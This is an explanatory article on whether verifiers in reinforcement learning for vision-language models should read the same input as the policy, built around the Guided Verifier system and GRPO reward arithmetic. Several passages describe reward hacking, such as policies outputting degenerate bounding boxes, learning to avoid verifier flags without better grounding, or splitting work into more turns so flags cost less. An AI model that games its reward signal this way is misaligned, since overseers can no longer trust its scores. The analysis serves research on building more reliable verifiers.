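# Whether reward models for multimodal reasoning should see the same input as the policy

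## What the policy reads and what the verifier reads

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Given a bar chart and a question about it, such a model can write out several steps of reasoning and then an answer. Developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a verifier scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The verifier can be a few lines of code that compare the policy's answer with an answer key, a general model prompted to grade (a judge), or a model trained specifically to give scores (a reward model).

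When the verifier is a model, its designer must decide what to include in its input. The verifier needs some record of what the policy wrote, and it usually gets the image and the user's question as well. But the policy often reads more than that. It may also have a system prompt, which sets standing rules for its replies, or a hint. In some recent systems, it also reads corrections that the verifier wrote while the policy was working on the problem. The designer can give the verifier this extra text or leave it out, and the choice can change what the policy learns, since the policy is trained on the verifier's scores.

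### From scores to training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics, is a widely used training algorithm for this purpose. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt will go, and credits the policy when the attempt goes better than predicted. GRPO drops this network and instead compares each solution with others sampled for the same problem. *S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific reasoning with images, attributes GRPO's popularity to its not needing the second network, though the model itself was trained with another algorithm.

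If the verifier gives solution $i$ the score $r_i$, the advantage of that solution is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the text of the solution more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Two further terms, a cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, keep the changes modest.

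Suppose the correct answer to a chart question is 12, and four sampled solutions end in 12, 6, 9 and 39. An accurate verifier scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If the verifier wrongly accepts the second solution, the scores become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now reinforces a wrong solution as strongly as the right one. It also reinforces the right one less than before and penalizes the remaining two more, although the scores of those three solutions haven't changed. If the verifier accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A mistaken score therefore also distorts training on the other solutions in the group, which is one reason the verifier's input matters.

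### Scoring answers and scoring steps

The scores in that example were outcome rewards, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as 1 if the verifier finds the final answer $y$ correct for the input $x$, and 0 otherwise. *LoopVL* (2026) uses this kind of reward for a vision-language model. The model samples a group of responses for each image and question, and only those whose final answer matches the reference earn a reward. Such rewards are easy to compute but coarse, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of the response. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) identifies this as a particular weakness for image reasoning, where the small share of the text that depends on the picture largely determines whether the answer is right.

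An outcome reward can also credit a solution whose reasoning contradicts its final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a solution that derives −11 but gives 10 as its final answer. Since 10 matches the answer key, the solution earns full reward.

A process reward scores the intermediate steps instead. With $z_1, z_2, \dots$ for the steps, the textbook writes it as

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_t r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

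so the score of each step depends on the input and on the reasoning so far. Researchers first developed the approach at length for mathematics in text, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several reward models that now do the same for reasoning about images. GRPO has a version for step scores too. It normalises all the step scores in a group together, and then gives each piece of text the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. A score for the third step therefore also changes the credit that the first and second steps receive. The textbook's verdict is that process rewards give denser feedback, but that they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly.

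In a simple set-up, the $x$ in the formula is just the problem. When the policy also works from a system prompt and corrections, the formula doesn't specify whether $x$ is what the user sent or everything the policy read. The difference hardly matters if the verifier is a rule that compares two answer strings, but it can matter a good deal if the verifier is a model that judges reasoning.

### Grounding and reward hacking

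Two ideas recur in arguments over what a verifier should read. The first is grounding, the degree to which a statement or a score depends on what the image shows. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that wrote a fluent step assuming a "cylindrical hole" in a pictured object. The object had no hole, but VisualPRM, a reward model for image reasoning, rewarded the step, so neither the step nor its score was grounded. Wang, Guan and colleagues distinguish errors in reading the image, such as a misread value or a wrong spatial relation, from errors of reasoning, such as bad arithmetic. They point out that one cannot tell from a low step score alone which kind of error occurred, or whether the policy or the verifier misread the picture.

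A true statement can also be ungrounded if the policy guessed it from the wording of the question. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) therefore measures dependence on the image directly. Its method hides the regions that a piece of reasoning attends to most and records how much the probability the model assigns to that reasoning drops. A small drop suggests that the reasoning depended little on those regions.

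Reward hacking means raising the training score without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from tasks in which the policy must draw a box around an object. Without getting better at finding objects, some policies learned to output boxes that were a single pixel in size or covered the whole image, because the scoring rule gave these boxes inflated scores.

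Reward hacking and poor visual grounding often occur together. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the training reward from true correctness and attributes much of the gap between them to the trouble inexpensive automatic rewards have checking visual evidence. A verifier that cannot tell real observations from invented ones rewards both equally.

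### One round of a guided solution

What the verifier reads matters most when the verifier also talks to the policy. *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, and this section uses its notation. The image $v$ and the user's question $q$ together make up the source input. The policy's reasoning steps are $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, and $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ are pieces of guidance, text that the verifier writes to the policy in the middle of a solution. The policy's instructions are everything it reads besides the source input and its own steps: the system prompt, format rules, hints and guidance.

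One of their worked cases uses a bar chart with a red "tin" bar and a blue "ace" bar for each of several words. The task is to sum the values in the group labelled "ruling".

1. The policy reads its standing instructions, $v$ and $q$. It writes $o_1$, which picks out the two relevant bars and asks what their exact values are.
2. The verifier gives $o_1$ a passing score and writes $g_1$, which directs the policy to read the two values off the chart and then add them.
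3. The policy now has $g_1$ in its input as well. It writes $o_2$: the tin bar ends at 3 and the ace bar at 9.
4. The verifier has to score $o_2$.

The verifier approves the step and asks for the sum, the policy answers 12, and the exchange ends. In this system, the policy sees all its own earlier steps but only the most recent guidance.

The designer's choice takes effect at the fourth point. The policy wrote $o_2$ after reading $g_1$, and the designer could let the verifier read $g_1$ too. A high score might then reward the step for agreeing with the bars in the chart or for following the guidance. In the chart example the step does both, so whether the verifier reads $g_1$ makes no visible difference.

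In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, the question is how many baseballs are in four buckets, and the correct answer is 20. The policy's reasoning put 6 in each bucket. The verifier accepted this count and gave guidance to multiply 6 by 4. The policy did so, and the verifier approved the resulting answer of 24. The last step followed the guidance and its arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the count of 6 did not come from the picture. By design, this verifier does not read its own earlier guidance. That was evidently not enough to make it recount the baseballs, and the reasoning it did read still contained the false count.

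### Four input views

A model's input view is the exact set of texts and images it receives when it acts or scores. The policy's and verifier's views can differ in more than guidance.

Some verifiers read less than the policy. One judge that Jia and colleagues used in training received the question, reasoning and answer as text, without the image. Others read more. *StructReward* (2026) compares the intermediate results in the policy's steps with those in a reference solution, which is available only during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues mention ContextRL, whose reward model receives full reference solutions. Argos, a verifier that Tan, Peng and colleagues describe in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025), reads the image, the question, and the policy's reasoning and answer. It also has the correct answer and can call on detection and segmentation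 models to check whether a point the policy named falls on the object in question.

| Input view | What the verifier reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source input and reasoning only | $v$, $q$ and the steps $o$ | The step verifier of Wang, Guan and colleagues |
| The same plus the policy's instructions | $v$, $q$, $o$, and also system prompt, hints or guidance $g$ | A variant in which Sun and colleagues add the verifier's earlier responses to its input |
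| Less than the policy | $q$ and $o$, without the image $v$ | The text judge of Jia and colleagues |
| More than the policy | Material the policy never receives, such as a reference answer or a closer view of the image | Argos, from Tan and colleagues |

Real systems do not always fit one row. A rule that matches answers against a key receives the key, which the policy does not, but neither the image nor the reasoning. A single training run can also contain several verifiers with different inputs. Jia and colleagues' study includes an answer-matching rule, a reward model that reads the image and scores each step, and judges that work from text alone. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) uses one model to judge the final answer and a separate vision-language model to judge the evidence in the image regions the policy has zoomed in on. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a system's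 verifier shares the policy's input, so it is safer to ask about each score separately.

The dispute is between the first two rows. In the first, the policy and the verifier have separate views. In the second, they share one, so the verifier reads everything the policy read. The dispute is about everything the training set-up adds to the source input. Both rows already include the user's question $q$, which is part of the source input, so in either case the verifier can check whether the policy met a demand in $q$, such as for a whole number or a one-word reply.

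With the policy, the verifier model, the image $v$ and the user's question $q$ fixed, the verifier can score a step $o_t$ from $v$, $q$ and the steps up to $o_t$, or from all of these plus the policy's instructions. We can then ask which score is more often right about the step, and which kind of score leads to a better policy after many rounds of training. The second question needs its own evidence because training favours whatever the verifier overrates. An error that is rare in a fixed collection of solutions can therefore become common once the policy is learning from the scores.

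Separate views also withhold less than the name suggests. A verifier that never sees the policy's prompt still has its own, and its designer can include any standing rule the verifier needs. Sun and colleagues did this with the format of the final answer, which they specify in both the policy's instructions and the verifier's prompt. Guidance is harder to handle this way because it differs in every solution, so no one can write it into a prompt in advance.

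The other two rows of the table are useful mostly as indirect evidence. Experiments that remove the image from the verifier's input, or add a reference answer to it, can show that scores and policies are sensitive to what the verifier reads. They cannot show what happens when the policy's own instructions are added.

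## The theoretical case for separate inputs, and its limits

In an appendix to their paper, Sun and colleagues argue that the verifier should not see its own earlier guidance. The policy needs the guidance to act on corrections, but the verifier does not need it. If the verifier saw it, it might give a step a high score because the policy had followed the guidance, whether or not the image supports the step. Sun and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and they worry about a loop in which the verifier makes a mistake, the policy repeats it, and the verifier scores the repeated mistake highly because it matches the guidance. Training on such scores would teach the policy to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

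The appendix makes this argument in words. A small formula, which is not theirs, shows how strong the bias would have to be.

### When obedience pays

Suppose the verifier scores a step as

$$s = (1-w)\,G + w\,C$$

where $G$ is 1 if the image supports the step and 0 if not, $C$ is 1 if the step does what the guidance asked and 0 if not, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the verifier gives to compliance. When the guidance is right, a step that follows it is also grounded and earns 1 whatever $w$ is.

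Suppose the verifier's guidance is wrong. The ace bar in the previous section's chart ends at 9, but the guidance is to use 6. A policy that writes 6 is compliant but ungrounded and receives a reward of $w$, while a policy that writes 9 receives $1-w$. Following the wrong guidance therefore gets the higher reward when $w$ exceeds one half.

GRPO makes that threshold sharper. If half the solutions in a group write 6 and half write 9, and these scores are the whole reward, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $|1-2w|/2$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 for any $w$ other than one half, so a verifier with $w = 0.51$ reinforces the wrong reading as strongly as one with $w = 1$.

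The threshold also assumes that at least one solution in the group reads the bar correctly. If one solution complies and writes 6 while three others write different wrong values, the scores are $w$, 0, 0 and 0, and the first gets an advantage of about +1.73 for any $w$ above zero. So on problems the policy can rarely solve, even a small reward for compliance could be enough to reinforce it.

Sun and colleagues' reward limits the damage because it gives a match with the answer key a weight of 0.8 and the verifier's step scores only 0.1. But when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the answer term is the same for each and drops out of the advantage, which then depends only on the step scores and a format check.

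A fixed $w$ is probably too simple. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured how four open-weight models choose between a text and an image that contradict each other. They assembled 2,765 questions, each with a passage supporting one answer and an image supporting another, then blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random. A weighted sum predicted the models' preferences fairly well, explaining between 69% and 86% of the variance on combinations of damage it had not been fitted to:

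$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s_J$ is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence that the text and the image each supply alone, the two $\beta$s are the model's weights for text and vision, and $\pi_0$ is its prior leaning. If both weights are 1 and there is no prior leaning, a passage that contributes +2 and a clear image that contributes −3 give a total of −1, or a 27% chance of the text's answer. Blurring the image until it contributes only −1 raises that chance to 73% without changing the weights.

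If guidance affects a verifier the way these passages affected the models, the verifier will be most likely to follow it where the picture is hard to read, as with small labels and crowded charts. Guidance is also likely to be wrong most often in those places. Applying the result to verifiers is an extrapolation, because the models in the experiment were choosing answers, not scoring steps, and the text was not their own earlier advice.

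Sun and colleagues say that their design ensures "orthogonality", with the policy optimizing for agreement with the guidance and the verifier for agreement with the image. This describes the inputs better than the objectives. Their reward has terms for a correct answer, steps the verifier passes and format, but none for following guidance, so the policy learns to follow guidance only as far as doing so raises those terms. The two kinds of agreement aren't independent either, because good guidance comes from the image. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that separate views push $w$ towards zero by hiding the guidance from the verifier.

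### A perfect judge would not need the protection

A result in decision theory seems to count against hiding anything from a judge. It holds that evidence that takes no resources to obtain cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call this result a cornerstone of the field and credit it to I. J. Good. A judge that has read the guidance can still give whatever score it would have given without it, so its best available score is at least as good as before. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, which would also cover a judge's reading of a blurry chart.

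For guidance one can go further. Sun and colleagues keep their verifier frozen and run it at temperature 0, meaning that it always picks its most probable next word and does not sample at random. It wrote its last guidance after reading the image, the question and the policy's steps so far, and all of that is still in its input when it scores the next step. A perfect reasoner in its position could therefore work out what it must have said. Leaving the guidance out would hide nothing from such a reasoner, and putting it in would tell it nothing new. So in this system both the harm and any benefit of showing the guidance have to come from the verifier's limitations. (The same is not true of a hint or a system prompt that somebody else wrote, which the verifier has no way to reconstruct.)

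Good's result depends on the agent being free to ignore information, and real verifiers lack that freedom. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) includes a theorem showing that, for cautious agents who are unsure of the probabilities themselves, free information can have negative value if they must act on it and cannot ignore it. A language model is arguably closer to these agents than to Good's, because everything in its input can affect its score, including a sentence it has been told to disregard.

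Some evidence suggests that true and relevant material can make a real judge worse. In text-only experiments, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked language models to find errors in summaries of news articles. Showing the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that identified a real defect. Also showing it a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, though a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. These results support the premise that extra input can mislead a judge, but they leave open whether guidance does, because a reference summary is not the judge's own advice.

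Good's result also assumes that nobody changes their behavior in response to what the judge knows. *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2005) models experts who care about their reputations and finds that an employer can be worse off observing an expert's actions as well as the results. The expert starts to ignore useful private knowledge and act as an able expert would be expected to. A policy that can see a 9 but writes 6 to match the guidance would be doing something similar. The parallel is loose because *The wrong kind of transparency* concerns whether the employer sees the action, and a verifier sees the policy's step under either input view. A frozen verifier's standards also stay fixed as the policy adapts, while an employer's would change. A designer free to pick any scoring rule could pick one that ignores the guidance, so showing the guidance to the verifier would do no harm.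 But nobody can specify a neural verifier's scoring rule that exactly, and the case for separate views depends on this limitation.

### How guidance gets back in

Under separate views the verifier still reads the policy's steps, and those often repeat the guidance.

In one transcript published by Sun and colleagues, the task was to say how far a line must turn to become parallel to another. The verifier wrote that an angle was 50° and should be 70°, so the line had to turn by 20°. The policy's next step contained all three figures, but it wrongly explained the 50° as the complement of 70°, which is actually 20°. The verifier passed the step and ended the exchange. The final answer of 20° was correct, but the verifier had approved a false justification for a conclusion it had supplied itself. In another transcript, the policy thanked the verifier for a correction and later said it would carry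 out a check "as requested". Even a verifier that couldn't see the instruction could tell from those words that there was one and that the policy claimed to be following it.

If a share $\ell$ of the guidance's influence survives in the policy's wording, the compliance weight under separate views is roughly $\ell w$ rather than zero. With $w = 0.7$ and $\ell = 0.8$, it is 0.56, still above one half. The share may also change during training, because the policy will learn to restate the guidance more if steps that restate it get better scores.

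Claims in the policy's text could well sway a verifier that also has the image. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that when a relevant text contradicted the image, vision-language models tended to go with the text, usually more than half the time, and that open models did so more than proprietary ones. Barua and colleagues attribute this largely to the text supplying stronger evidence, since an answer stated outright is easier to use than a picture. A step that says "the ace bar ends at 6" states its answer outright in the same way.

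The two input views still differ despite the leak. The 6 in the policy's step appears as a claim the verifier has been asked to check, whereas the same 6 in the verifier's own earlier guidance would appear as something it had already decided. The second would probably influence the verifier's judgment more, and the anchoring experiments covered later bear on how much.

### Misreading the same picture twice

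The formula has so far treated $G$ as a fact about the image, but a verifier has only its own reading of the image. If its feedback said to use 6 because it misread the bar, it will probably misread the bar the same way when it scores the step. A policy that writes 6 then gets full marks, and one that writes the correct value, 9, gets none, even with $w = 0$. Separate views stop the verifier from copying its earlier feedback, but it can still misread the image the same way again.

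Let $m$ be the share of wrong guidance that comes from a misreading the verifier would repeat. Averaged over cases of wrong guidance, an obedient step earns $m + (1-m)w$ and a grounded step earns $(1-m)(1-w)$. With perfect separation, $w$ is zero, and the obedient step still earns more if $m$ is above one half. When $m$ is smaller, separation can make the grounded step earn more, and it matters over a wider range of $w$ than the simple formula suggested. At $m = 0.3$, for example, the obedient step earns more once $w$ passes about 0.29 instead of 0.5. Separate views therefore help with slips that a fresh look would catch, but not with stable errors of perception.

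Several features of the system make stable errors likely. Sun and colleagues start the policy and the verifier from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. When they train the verifier, they freeze its vision tower, the part of the network that turns the image into numbers for the language part to use. The verifier therefore encodes images the same way as the model the policy started from. It also runs at temperature 0, so it won't produce a different reading by chance, though a change in the surrounding text could still lead to one. The miscounted baseballs in the previous section are consistent with this, since both models accepted 6 per bucket.

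False beliefs persist in the same way as false readings. In a geometry problem whose correct answer is 35°, the verifier (here the base model, without the special training) suggested that an angle on a circle is half of the angle inside the circle that faces the same arc. That holds if the inner angle is at the center, but this one was not known to be. The policy halved 110° to get 55°, and the verifier approved, calling the half-angle rule a standard pattern. Under the protocol Sun and colleagues describe, the verifier's input did not include its earlier suggestion. It may have been swayed by the policy's repetition of the rule, or it may have believed the rule all along, and one transcript isn't enough to determine which.

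Research on text suggests that building the verifier on a different model would only partly avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they share a developer or base architecture and when they are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as capability rises. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), where two models judged the same fixed claims, the correlation between their errors was 0.25, and both wrongly accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Monitors that read the models' internal activity instead of their written verdicts cut this to 9.1% because they were more accurate, but their errors were no less correlated. At a correlation of 0.25, a second model could still catch many mistakes,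 and it has a much better chance of doing so than a model that checks its own earlier reading of the same image.

### What the error theorem covers

Sun and colleagues also offer a theorem about guided reasoning. Suppose a solution has $T$ steps and the policy gets each one wrong with probability $\epsilon$. Working alone, it produces a fully valid solution with probability

$$P_{\text{alone}} = (1-\epsilon)^T$$

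Now add a verifier that misses a share $\delta$ of the errors and never rejects a correct step. A step stays wrong only if the policy errs and the verifier misses it, so

$$P_{\text{guided}} = (1-\epsilon\delta)^T$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.3$ and $T = 10$, guidance raises the probability of a valid solution from about 0.35 to 0.74. The theorem doesn't require the two models' errors to be independent, because $\delta$ is the probability that the reward model misses an error, given that the policy has made one. Shared misperception makes $\delta$ larger, and at $\delta = 0.8$ guidance raises the probability only to about 0.43.

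Real verifiers also reject correct steps. If they do so at a rate $\alpha$, the chance that a step ends up valid is $(1-\epsilon)(1-\alpha) + \epsilon(1-\delta)$, and guidance beats working alone only if

$$\epsilon(1-\delta) > (1-\epsilon)\,\alpha$$

In the example, this requires $\alpha$ below about 0.078. The limit is tight because correct steps outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the verifier has many more chances to spoil a correct step than to fix a wrong one. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the probability of a valid solution has already dropped from 0.74 to 0.46.

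The algebra is right, but it assumes that every error the verifier catches becomes a valid step. That assumption failed in two of the published transcripts, both from the same circle problem, with checkpoints of the policy itself serving as the verifier. One checkpoint flagged an unjustified assumption and then accepted the wrong answer. The other objected to the assumption twice, got nearly the same reasoning back, and on the third round declared it "contextually appropriate". Kumar and colleagues measured correction on a text instruction-following task, where their model's first drafts satisfied 84% of the constraints. Revision raised this to 90% when the model was given a perfect list of the constraints it had failed, and to 87% when it was simply told to revise. If only half of the caught errors are fixed, the 0.74 in the example falls to 0.51.

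On the other hand, the model overstates the harm of false rejections because it counts every rejected correct step as lost. In another transcript, the verifier rejected a correct angle of 40°, but the policy derived 40° again and kept it, so the error only wasted a round.

The bigger limitation for choosing an input view is that the theorem represents the verifier by two numbers, $\delta$ and $\alpha$, without relating either to what the verifier reads. Confirmation bias would raise $\delta$ under a shared view. But a verifier that can see its own request might also be less likely to reject a terse but correct reply, which would lower $\alpha$. Suppose separate views give $\delta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, while a shared view gives 0.4 and 0.01. With the same $\epsilon$ and $T$, the shared view does better, 0.61 to 0.56. These figures are invented, and others would reverse the result, so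 the theorem supports having a good verifier but not a particular input view.

### Why critics are a weak precedent

Giving two networks different inputs has a long history in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues contrast their design with standard actor-critic methods, in which the two networks often receive the same input. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts reward, like the network that PPO trains and GRPO drops.

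In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained robot policies in a simulator. The actor saw only camera images, while the critic received the simulator's full state, such as the exact positions of the arm and the block. This improved performance significantly, and the policies also worked on a real robot. The full state is not available outside the simulator, but the robot did not need it because only the actor runs after training.

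Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) later explained part of the benefit in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. An actor with limited memory can confuse situations that call for different actions, a problem they call aliasing. They proved that giving a linear critic the state removes the error terms that aliasing would otherwise add.

It is tempting to read this as support for separate views, but a critic and a verifier do different jobs. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give a formula for the quantity that drives learning, which amounts to

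$$\text{learning signal} = R + \gamma V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

$R$ is the reward for the action just taken, the two $V$s are the critic's predictions before and after that action, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, the simulator set $R$ to 1 if the object was close enough to its goal and to 0 otherwise, so the critic did not determine whether the robot had succeeded.

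If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0 in a single decision, a critic that predicts 0.8 gives them advantages of 0.2 and −0.8, and a critic that predicts 0.2 gives them 0.8 and −0.2. The right action has the higher advantage in both cases. A bad critic makes learning slower and noisier, and can bias it in tasks with several steps, but the critic's targets come from actual rewards, which tend to correct its errors. But a verifier's score replaces $R$. If the verifier gives the wrong action 1 and the right action 0, training will reinforce the wrong action, and no later reward will reveal the mistake unless there is also an answer key.

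The known problem with asymmetric critics doesn't carry over either. Baisero and Amato proved that a critic that reads only the state is generally ill-defined or biased when the actor works from memory. The critic has to predict the actor's behavior to predict future reward, and that behavior depends on what the actor has seen. Baisero and Amato's remedy is to give the critic the actor's history as well as the state. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) does this for drones that chase a target by camera, reusing the actor's memory network inside the critic. A verifier that checks whether a bar ends at 9 doesn't need the policy's view for this reason, because it isn't predicting what the policy will do, and the policy's instructions don't change where the bar ends.

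The analogy would hold better for a verifier that scores a step by the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. That score predicts whether the policy will succeed, and good guidance makes success more likely. Unlike a verifier that checks facts in the image, this one would therefore have a reason to read the guidance.

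## The direct test: a verifier that does not see its own guidance

Sun and colleagues released the Guided Verifier system in February 2026, and an appendix to their paper comes closest to directly testing the two input views. The verifier normally does not see its own earlier guidance, and the appendix compares this design with variants that include earlier verifier responses. The normal design performs better. The strength of this evidence depends on the rest of the system, because the verifier's input affects its advice as well as its scores, and its training may have suited it to one kind of input more than the other.

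### Two models with different inputs

Each solution is a conversation between the policy and the verifier. At turn $t$, the policy's input is

$$I_t^{\pi} = P^{\pi} \oplus v \oplus q \oplus o_{<t} \oplus g_{t-1}$$

where $P^{\pi}$ is its system prompt, $o_{<t}$ stands for all its earlier steps, $g_{t-1}$ is the latest guidance, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces end to end. Older guidance drops out, which Sun and colleagues intend as a way to keep the correction focused. Once the policy has written $o_t$, the verifier's input is

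$$I_t^{V} = P^{V} \oplus v \oplus q \oplus o_{\le t}$$

where $P^{V}$ is the verifier's own system prompt and $o_{\le t}$ includes the new step. Neither the guidance nor the policy's system prompt is in it.

The verifier replies with a short comment, which becomes $g_t$, and a score of 1 if it finds no hallucination in the step or 0 if it finds one. Its prompt defines hallucination broadly, as any invented, unsupported or incorrect content, so bad arithmetic counts as well as a misread picture. The prompt also requires the verifier to let the policy lead, give only the smallest hint needed for the next step, and never calculate the final result. The verifier doesn't always comply. In the problem about turning a line until it is parallel to another, it calculated the 20° itself. The verifier ends the conversation by sending a stop marker, and during training it gets at most ten turns.

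One published transcript shows the system working as intended. The policy had to choose the integral for the area between two curves, and it took $x = 2$ as the right-hand edge of the region because the graph has a label there. The verifier replied that the label marks where one curve crosses the horizontal axis, not where the two curves meet, and told the policy to set the two equations equal. The curves meet at $x = 1.5$, and the policy switched to the correct option.

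### What the verifier learned from

To train the verifier, Sun and colleagues first generated conversations between a model playing a guide and another playing a solver, using 2,792 images from the MM_Math collection of mathematics problems. GPT-4o then judged every solver reply ten times. They labeled a reply positive if GPT-4o approved it at least seven times and negative if GPT-4o approved it three times or fewer, and discarded the rest. The resulting dataset, CoRe, has 2,792 dialogues and 26,360 labels on individual steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on these dialogues to write the guide's replies and the scores.

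Only 1,406 of the labels, about 5%, are negative. A verifier that approved everything would agree with about 95% of them, so agreement would be a poor measure of how well the verifier catches errors. The share of wrong steps it passes and the share of correct steps it rejects would be more useful, but neither is in the published tables.

One of the filters further reduces the data relevant to this question. Sun and colleagues dropped every dialogue in which more than 15% of the steps were hallucinated. The average dialogue has about nine labelled steps, so it would be kept with one hallucinated step (11%) but dropped with two (22%). A dialogue needs at least 14 labelled steps to be kept with two. CoRe must therefore contain few cases in which the solver makes a mistake, reads the guide's reply and makes another mistake. Those are the cases from which a verifier would learn to keep objecting,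 or to notice that its own advice had misled the solver.

The number of steps per turn also changes between the two stages of training. In CoRe, the solver writes one small step per turn, and dialogues average about ten solver turns. During reinforcement learning, the policy may write three to six short steps per turn, and the verifier gives them a single score. A score of 0 means that something in the turn looked wrong to the verifier, but it doesn't identify which step.

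### How a weight of 0.1 can decide the advantage

For the reinforcement learning itself, Sun and colleagues freeze the verifier and sample eight guided conversations for each problem in Geometry-3k, a set of geometry questions. The reward for a conversation is

$$R = 0.8\, r_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{fmt}}, \qquad r_{\text{ver}} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{fail}}}{T}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches the key, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required format, and $N_{\text{fail}}$ is the number of the policy's $T$ turns that the verifier scored 0.

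Once every answer in a group is right, the verifier's small weight no longer limits its influence. Suppose four solutions all reach the correct answer in the right format, each in five turns, and the verifier flags one turn in one of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.995 and a standard deviation of about 0.0087, so the advantages are about +0.58 for each unflagged solution and −1.73 for the flagged one. A reward difference of 0.02 produces the same advantages as a difference of 1 would. In a group of eight, the size Sun and colleagues use, the flagged solution gets about −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38 each.

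The flag matters far less when only some of the answers are correct. Suppose the fourth solution still has a flagged turn, but one of the other three is unflagged and gives a wrong answer. The rewards become 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.98, and the advantages about +0.60, +0.60, −1.73 and +0.54. Training then reinforces the flagged solution almost as strongly as the two correct, unflagged ones. Sun and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the policy gets positive feedback for recovering from errors as well as for avoiding them. But every turn in a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the error as much as the recovery.

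As a policy improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, and false rejections then do more harm. In the transcript where the verifier rejected a correct angle of 40°, one of the two turns was flagged. If this happened in training, and the other seven solutions in the group were correct and had no flags, the flagged solution would get a reward of 0.95 while the others got 1, and its advantage would again be −2.65. The policy would learn to avoid a correct derivation because the verifier had misjudged it.

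The formula also affects how much the policy leans on the verifier. Sun and colleagues work out when the policy gains from writing a doubtful step that will draw a correction. The flag costs $0.1/T$, and if the correction raises the chance of a right answer by $\Delta P$, it brings in $0.8\,\Delta P$. Asking for help in this way pays when

$$\Delta P > \frac{0.1/T}{0.8} = \frac{1}{8T}$$

which is 2.5 percentage points for a five-turn conversation. They argue that the policy will start out dependent and become independent, because the verifier can add less and less as the policy improves. The derivation uses raw rewards, before GRPO rescales them, so the real threshold varies from group to group. The policy could also make flags cheaper by spreading its work over more turns, since one flag in two turns halves $r_{\text{ver}}$ and one flag in ten reduces it only to 0.9.

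In the training curves, guided training reached a higher reward and a lower hallucination rate than plain GRPO. If the hallucination rate is the share of turns the verifier flags, the lower rate is weak evidence of better grounding, because training a policy to avoid flags will reduce the rate whether the policy reads images better or has only learned what the verifier does not flag.

### What the benchmark results compare

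Sun and colleagues test the system on MathVerse and MathVista, two sets of mathematics problems with pictures, and on MMMU, which also covers other subjects. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter models' accuracy in percent. The untrained verifier is the base model without training on CoRe.

| Policy | Verifier at test time | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MathVista algebra | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
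| Base model | None | 46.83 | 67.31 | 64.06 | 62.44 |
| Base model | Untrained | 45.69 | 63.46 | 69.75 | 63.00 |
| Base model | Trained on CoRe | 47.23 | 70.67 | 69.40 | 64.22 |
| Plain GRPO | None | 47.77 | 73.56 | 72.60 | 67.33 |
| Guided-GRPO | Untrained | 49.62 | 76.44 | 75.80 | 69.56 |
| Guided-GRPO | Trained on CoRe | 51.07 | 77.88 | 76.51 | 72.11 |

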